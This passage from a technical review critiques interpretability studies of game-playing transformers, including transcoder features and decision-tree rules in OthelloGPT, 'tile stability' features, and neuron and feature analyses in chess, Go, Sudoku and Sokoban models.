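Replacing an MLP with its transcoder kept accuracy between 99.3% and 99.6%. Zhang concludes that any features that remain hard to interpret reflect the model's own representations, not poor training. This doesn't quite follow, because the training objective has no term for matching the MLP's output. A transcoder could make the same moves likely through a different computation, and its features would describe that computation rather than the MLP's.

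To interpret the features, Zhang fitted decision trees that predict whether each feature is on, after leaving out features with too few examples. The trees could use up to ten tests in a row and about 700 yes/no inputs. The results were:

| Layer | Features ever active | Features with a tree | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Distinct rules | Features sufficient for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
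| 0 | 543 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 243 | 291 |
| 1 | 820 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 438 | 205 |
| 2 | 1,075 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 617 | 743 |
| 3 | 1,422 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 845 | 301 |
| 4 | 896 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 515 | 265 |
| 5 | 3,151 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 2,907 | 800 |

Many of the clearest rules are simple. One layer-0 feature is on until someone plays on either of two particular squares. A layer-1 feature detects the endgame, firing when the board holds at least 28 discs and fewer than three moves are legal. By layer 4, though, about three quarters of the features with good trees need five to ten tests in a row.

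Whether the decline with depth is steady depends on the threshold. The share of features above 0.99 falls with each layer, but the share above 0.90 falls only until layer 3 and then rises, to 70.8% in layer 5. Rules can therefore still describe some of the last layer's features, though Zhang gives the layer-5 trees little weight because most are too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

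The scores may also be too high for features that rarely fire, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature was on and off. Suppose a feature is on in 1% of positions, and a rule correctly flags 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a balanced sample, its F1 score is 0.99. In 10,000 ordinary positions, it would flag 99 correctly and 99 wrongly, so its precision would be 0.50 and its F1 score 0.66. If the positions used for testing were balanced too, some of the near-perfect rules could have much lower F1 scores in real games.

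Zhang also edited features to check that they affect predictions. After a move on square 32 (the thesis numbers the squares from 0 to 35), Zhang swapped the activations of two layer-0 features, one for "the last move was 32" and the other for "the last move was 18". The total probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

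In layer 4, Zhang found nine features whose rules involved the state of square 8, which held an opponent's disc. Setting all nine to zero raised the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc from 0.02% to 7.37%. Setting only three to zero raised it to 5.55%. After the edit, the moves that depended on the disc kept most of their probability, which fell from 25.7% to 21.8%. All the edits used a single game, so they show that some features matter but not how many do.

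### Does superposition limit the trees fitted to neurons?

Zhang argues that superposition kept Singh and colleagues' trees for neurons from reaching an R² much above 0.8, and that sparse features remove this ceiling. The evidence is a comparison between two studies that differ in almost everything:

| | Singh and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Units | neurons | transcoder features |
| Board | eight by eight | six by six |
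| Model | 8 layers, width 512 | 6 layers, width 128 |
| Maximum tree depth | 4 | 10 |
| Yes/no inputs | 320 | about 700 |
| What the tree predicts | how strongly the unit fires | whether the unit is on |
| Score | R² | F1 |

The difference in scores could produce the ceiling by itself. Suppose a neuron is on in 10% of positions, with an activation of 1 in half of them and 3 in the other half. A tree that predicts exactly when the neuron is on, but not how strongly, has an F1 score of 1. Its R² is highest if it predicts an activation of 2 whenever the neuron is on. The average squared error is then 0.1 and the variance of the activation is 0.46, so R² is 1 − 0.1/0.46, or about 0.78, even if the neuron isn't polysemantic.

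Zhang didn't fit trees to the raw neurons of the six-by-six model, which would have been the most direct test. The feature counts don't establish superposition among those neurons either. In four of the six layers, about 200 to 300 transcoder features, fewer than the 512 neurons they replaced, were enough to keep accuracy near its original level. The neurons could still represent these features in superposition, but there are enough neurons to represent them without it.

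Missing inputs may also limit the trees. For only 13.3% of transcoder features did a random forest, which combines many trees, fit well where a single tree failed. For another 13.1%, neither method achieved an F1 score above 0.9, and Zhang concludes that the inputs lack the facts these features respond to.

Different inputs may also partly explain why the two studies found opposite trends with depth. Zhang's inputs include the six most recent moves and which squares appear in the list of moves. These suit early layers, which gather information from earlier moves. Singh and colleagues gave their trees only the current board, the last move and the discs it flipped, which suit neurons in later layers that detect board patterns. Zhang's trees also had summaries of the legal moves, such as counts, but apparently no input for whether a particular square was legal. They would therefore need to be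 large to describe a last-layer feature for "this move is legal", like those in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, even though the attribute is simple.

The two models' layers don't correspond by number either. Layer 5 is the last layer in Zhang's model, so its closest counterpart in OthelloGPT may be layer 7, which Singh and colleagues also found hard to describe. But this wouldn't explain why Zhang's layers 3 and 4 have so few near-perfect rules.

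### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would fit decision trees to the neurons and the transcoder features of the same MLP. Both sets of trees would need the same inputs, the same maximum depth and the same positions, sampled as they occur in games. The inputs should include the recent moves and whether each square is a legal move. Reporting both F1 and R² would separate errors about when a unit fires from errors about how strongly it fires.

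Computing F1 for a GELU neuron requires choosing a threshold, because the neuron doesn't have an exact off state as a transcoder feature does. A researcher would have to choose the neurons' thresholds on one set of games and test them on another. Two further versions of the experiment could show where any advantage comes from. The first would keep the neurons but give the trees more inputs or more depth, and the second would keep the trees the same but replace the neurons with features. Superposition would be the better explanation only if the second change helped much more than the first.

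A transcoder can have thousands of features that follow clear rules but contribute little to the output, so counting good rules is not enough. It would be more informative to replace all the units in the layer with their trees' predictions and measure how much the move predictions change. Singh and colleagues did this for neurons with good trees. For a transcoder, the change should be measured relative to the original model's predictions, so that the transcoder's own errors count against it. The change could be plotted against the total number of tests in all the trees, since 8,192 rules are harder to understand than 2,048 rules of the same length.

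### Do duplicate features belong to the model?

Zhang's layer-0 transcoder seems to contain little duplication, with 243 distinct rules for 258 features. The feature with 29 duplicates is in layer 2 and fires only on the last move of a game, when all four corners and three of the edges are full. Layer 2 has 647 features with trees but only 617 distinct rules, so 30 features repeat another feature's rule. If the duplicates all have the same tree, they account for 29 of those 30.

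Zhang suggests that training gives extra capacity to the most noticeable patterns. The penalty on active features does little to prevent this for a pattern that occurs once per game. In a game of 32 moves, 30 copies of a feature that fires only at the end add an average of less than one active feature per position to a layer that averages about 17.

Counting distinct rules can also miss duplicates. When two nearly identical features have ten-level trees, small differences in the data can change one of the tests, so their rules count as distinct. The 2,907 distinct rules in layer 5 are therefore weak evidence that its features do different things.

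Just 205 of layer 1's 820 features are enough for 99.5% accuracy, but this is not direct evidence of duplication either. Zhang removed the features that fired least often, and a rare feature can be irreplaceable in the few positions where it fires while hardly affecting average accuracy. Testing for redundancy would mean removing features with the same rule and checking whether the predictions change in the positions where those features fire.

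A comparison within Zhang's model suggests that much of the duplication depends on the dictionary. The layer 0 transcoder has 15 more features with trees than distinct rules, so about 6% of those features are repeats. A sparse autoencoder that Zhang trained on the residual stream after layer 0 has 617 features with trees but only 312 distinct rules, so about half are repeats. However, the two dictionaries describe different things, since the stream also contains the moves' embeddings and the output of attention.

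*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports many features with the same or nearly the same meaning. Its model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause, but the features could still come from either the model or its dictionaries. Shi and colleagues list one feature splitting into several as a known failure of sparse autoencoders.

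A transcoder can also merge duplicate neurons into one feature. If two neurons fire in the same positions and write the same vector, the MLP's output contains only their sum, which one feature can reproduce. The transcoder may also use two features for a single neuron that fires for two board patterns. We therefore can't infer the number of duplicate neurons from the number of duplicate features.

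Training several dictionaries on the same model, with different random seeds and sizes, would help find the source of the duplicates, because duplicates created by dictionary training should vary in number from one dictionary to the next. One could also merge two features that fire together and write in the same direction, then check that the transcoder's output stays the same. Even if it does, the MLP might still compute that output with several redundant neurons, and finding those requires ablating the neurons themselves.

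## Do single neurons represent strategy, and do the findings hold in chess and other games?

The attributes discussed so far (who owns a disc, whether the last move flipped it, and whether a move is legal) follow directly from the rules. Players also care about strategic attributes, which help them choose among the legal moves. An Othello player benefits from owning discs that the opponent can never flip, and a chess player benefits from controlling the centre of the board and threatening the opponent's pieces.

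The rules also determine some of these attributes, so a program can check exactly whether a knight attacks a queen and, with enough computing time, whether an Othello disc can ever flip again. Centre control is more a matter of judgement, so researchers rely on positions that experts have labelled.

### What random games reward

OthelloGPT is trained on random games, so representing good play doesn't help it predict the next move. Suppose one of ten legal moves takes a corner, which is usually an excellent move. If the model gave the corner a probability of 20% instead of 10% and split the rest equally among the other nine moves, its average loss would rise from 2.303 to 2.339.

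Zhang chose random games partly for this reason and left strategic measures out of the decision trees' inputs, so the trees couldn't have identified a feature as strategic.

A strategic attribute could still arise as a by-product of tracking the board. A disc in a corner never flips, because no line continues past the corner, so it keeps the colour of the player who placed it. A model that recognised permanent discs would have fewer colours to recompute. A neuron that marked these discs would help the model predict legal moves, so finding one wouldn't show that the model represents anything about winning.

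### Tile stability in OthelloGPT

Du and colleagues come closest to claiming that OthelloGPT represents a strategic attribute. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and found features that seem to represent "tile stability". A tile is stable if its disc can't be flipped for the rest of the game. They didn't test single neurons for stability.

They labelled 104,000 positions, 52 from each of 2,000 games, with an approximate definition. An occupied square counts as stable in any of these cases:

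- It is a corner.
- It is on an edge, next to a stable square.
- It is in the interior, and all eight of its neighbours are stable.

They then scored every feature against every square, counting a feature as on when its activation was above zero. The highest AUROC scores, 0.950 for H0 and 0.948 for A7, came from the second layer.

H0 and A7 are corners, where "stable" just means "occupied". OthelloGPT's first attention layer computes which squares are occupied, so a neuron can reach these scores without information about flips.

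The rule for edges doesn't mention colour either. Suppose A0 is mine, A1 is theirs and A2 is empty. A1 counts as stable because it is next to an occupied corner, but I can flip it at once by playing A2. The rule for interior squares can never take effect, because every interior square has interior neighbours, so the first one to become stable would need another to be stable already. If the code follows the written definition, "stability" therefore depends only on which edge and corner squares are full. The published lists of top scores fit this, since every square in them is on the edge of the board.

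One feature in the second layer has these scores down the right-hand edge:

| Square | A7 | B7 | C7 | D7 | E7 | F7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

A detector for "A7 is occupied" would produce a similar pattern, because the squares below A7 mostly become stable only after A7 is occupied. The squares further from A7 also need more of the edge to be filled.

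Another feature, in the fourth layer, scores above 0.8 for 26 different squares. It can hardly indicate which of them is stable, and may just track how far along the game is. Suppose a corner is equally likely to fill at any point in the last 60% of a game. A feature that switches on 58% of the way through every game would be on in 91% of the positions where the corner is full and off in 79% of the positions where it is empty. For an on/off feature, AUROC is the average of these two rates, so the feature would score 0.85 without responding to the corner.

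The results also vary with the random seed. Among the last-layer features that Du and colleagues list, 6 feature-square pairs score above 0.8 with one seed and 17 with the other. They acknowledge that this variability could mean the features represent more specific properties, such as corner and edge configurations, instead of stability itself. Given their definition, this is the more likely explanation. A better test would compare positions where the same squares are occupied but the discs' owners differ, so that a disc is permanent in one position and can still flip in the other.

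### Models trained on human games

Human players prefer some legal moves to others, so representing strategy could help a model predict their moves. Li and colleagues trained their second OthelloGPT on championship games, and its top-ranked move was illegal in 5.17% of test positions, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on random games. Yuan and Søgaard also trained models on championship games, but probed for the board state. No published study appears to examine individual neurons in a model trained on championship games.

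*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) suggests that the model performed poorly because the championship data contained only 132,921 games. That paper instead trained a chess model, often called Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games. Probes can read the board from Chess-GPT, but Karvonen and colleagues found that single dictionary features detected forks and pins poorly. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a similar model computes the board, which again concerns the rules. Nobody seems to have tested Chess-GPT's MLP neurons for strategic attributes.

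Stöckl (2021), in *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, trained versions of GPT-2 on written chess games and grouped neurons that were active together. In two example positions, one group was active on the parts of the text that give a square's row, and another on the parts that give its column and the piece. These groups respond to the notation, but two positions are too few to show whether they do anything else.

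### Six strategic concepts in a chess transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that represent six strategic concepts, including the knight outpost, an advanced square where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. They studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. It reads a text description of the current position instead of a list of moves.

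For each concept and layer, they looked for a list of weights v that gives positions with the concept a higher score than positions without it. Training minimised:

λ · (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₁₀₂₄|) + average of ReLU(v · r⁻ − v · r⁺)

Here r⁺ holds the layer's activations for a position with the concept, and r⁻ holds those for a position without it. The first term pushes weights towards zero, so only a few units should remain, and the second penalises pairs in the wrong order. Lomasov and colleagues describe the remaining units as the minimal set of neurons that distinguishes the concept.

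They don't report how many weights remained, so a concept could depend on three units or on 300. The formula doesn't determine the number either, because it reaches its minimum of zero when every weight is zero. Training must therefore have included another constraint or stopped early, and that choice would affect how many weights remain.

The units aren't MLP neurons either. Each r comes from the output of a whole layer and has 1,024 numbers, the width of the model's embeddings. These numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, and the choice of axes is arbitrary. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the direction (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and a concept that used one unit now uses two. So even a concept vector with a single non-zero weight would not show that one neuron represents the concept. The experiment shows how well a linear probe can read the concept from the residual stream.

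The probes were most accurate in the early layers, at around 80–85% for the clearest concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift away from human concepts. But the early layers are also closest to the raw board, and a probe may be able to recognise a concept such as "pawn play in the centre" from the locations of a few pawns. Ruling this out would require the same probe's accuracy on the raw board or on an untrained model, and Lomasov and colleagues report neither.

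They also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are no help. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the sparse concept vectors, in percent:

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
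| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop on Chess960 as 10–20%, but across the three kinds of probe they tried, it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and is usually below 10. They attribute the drop to the model's reliance on memorised patterns. However, probes trained on Chess960 did no better on average, so the new positions may be harder to classify. There may also be too few positions, since each probe has to fit 1,024 weights to fewer than 240 examples.

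### MLP neurons in Leela Chess Zero

The most direct evidence about MLP neurons comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that learned by playing against itself. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a 15-layer version in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. This version treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so a neuron can fire on some squares of a position but not others.

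They trained a transcoder for each MLP and a similar sparse dictionary for each attention layer. Three chess players then rated samples of units in a blind comparison, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Type of unit | Consistency of activations | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Sparse attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The low consistency score suggests that most of these neurons respond to a mixture of things. In OthelloGPT, by contrast, Singh and colleagues could describe 45% of layer 5 neurons with short rules. But the two studies measured different things. A neuron that fires for two unrelated patterns would probably look inconsistent to a chess player, although a small decision tree could describe it well. A minority of the neurons could also be consistent despite the average score of 2.05. Fitting rules to Leela's neurons would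 make the comparison fairer, but nobody appears to have done so.

Lin, Jin and colleagues did write rules for some of the dictionary features and checked when each feature was active:

| What the transcoder feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A pawn of the player to move | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A position the model considers nearly won | 89.9% | 41.6% |
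| A square where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The loss of a rook or queen because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The tactical features match their descriptions much less closely than the pawn feature does, and one has an F1 score of only 0.20. Lin, Jin and colleagues suspect that many features with low recall respond to narrower patterns than the rules describe.

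A simple feature can still have a large effect on strategy. In one position, the model gave a checkmating queen move a probability of 28.8%. Removing the pawn feature's activation on a single square, g2, raised this to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect (91.7%). The model could therefore be using a fact fixed by the rules to make a strategic decision, without any single unit that represents the strategy.

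In the same position, several units also share an attribute. The checkmate depends on a bishop that supports the queen, and three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about where bishops can move. Their output directions have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97. Blocking the information from the bishop's square in all three features lowered the checkmating move's probability from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this overstates the features' normal effect, because subtracting each contribution once would already have removed it.

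*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) points to the last MLP in another version of Leela as a place where strategic neurons might be found. The middle layers often find the winning move in a puzzle, but the model then outputs a different, usually quieter move. In 63.4% of these cases, the winning move was still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the last MLP must have changed the choice. When Sandmann et al. steered the model away from its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. But they measured this bias for whole layers and didn't identify which neurons in the last MLP were responsible.

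Earlier evidence that Leela looks ahead also doesn't isolate single neurons. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues changed the activations on whole squares and the connections made by attention heads. They found that the model represents future moves and relies on them in some positions.

### A fork detector that wasn't one

Maia-3 is a chess transformer that imitates human players and takes their skill rating as an input. Its published analyses also rely on learned features or units larger than single neurons. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a transcoder with 8,192 features for Maia-3. The paper annotates the first 20 features from each layer, which is close to a random sample. It reports that the features are highly interpretable and cover many chess concepts, but doesn't compare them with neurons.

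Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested which attention heads contribute to knight forks. A knight fork here is a knight move that attacks the king and queen at once, winning the queen because the opponent must rescue the king. Litman removed each of the model's 128 heads in turn, at skill ratings from 700 to 2500. At the highest rating, two heads in layers 5 and 7 accounted for 30% of the heads' total effect on knight forks. The experiment left the MLPs intact, so it doesn't show what neurons contribute.

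A single neuron could in principle detect a fork, which is an AND of two attacks. But showing that a neuron matters on a set of forks isn't enough to show that it detects them. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* describes an attention head in Maia-3 that at first seemed to detect knight forks. Further tests showed that it responds to knight moves according to how much they threaten, and that its main effect is to suppress pointless ones. Comparing forks only with quiet knight moves can't distinguish a unit that promotes forks from one that suppresses quiet moves, because both give the same difference. Testing knight moves that make other threats, and measuring whether the unit raises or lowers each move's logit, would distinguish them.

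### Other games

No study appears to have examined single neurons in a Go transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) compares attention maps with strategic ideas in two Go games. In one map, the model attends only to white stones that survive to the end of the game. In another, it attends to stones that can escape capture through a particular sequence of moves. These examples are suggestive, but they concern attention rather than single neurons and were not tested systematically.

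*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to language models that play tic-tac-toe and tests whether groups of features match the stage of the game or the strategic situation. The autoencoders learned their features from general text, so this is again evidence about learned features, not neurons.

The clearest single-neuron findings in a transformer for another game come from Kniazev and Fijalkow, whose Sudoku model has neurons that detect cells with only one possible digit. In Sudoku, rules and strategy largely coincide, because a digit that the rules force is also the right one to write. These neurons therefore extend the findings about rules to a second game, but they don't show that a neuron can represent a preference among several legal moves.

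Some networks that aren't transformers do have single units for something closer to strategy. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get stuck without a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a recurrent network trained to solve these puzzles. The network carries an internal state from step to step, made up of channels that each work like one neuron copied to every square. Many channels represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The rules don't determine where the player will go, so these channels represent part of the network's plan.

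*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) compares how well sparse autoencoder features and single channels predict the network's actions. The features had F1 scores 5.9% lower on average than single channels, and probes that combined all the channels did about as well as single ones. This network's state has only 32 channels per square in each layer, and Leela's layers are far wider, so the result doesn't contradict the ratings from Leela. But it shows that the advantage of sparse features over neurons depends on the network.

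In an earlier study, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents, also with a recurrent network, to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game. One neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games, this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron represented it. Whether one neuron or several represent an attribute can therefore depend on how long the network has trained.
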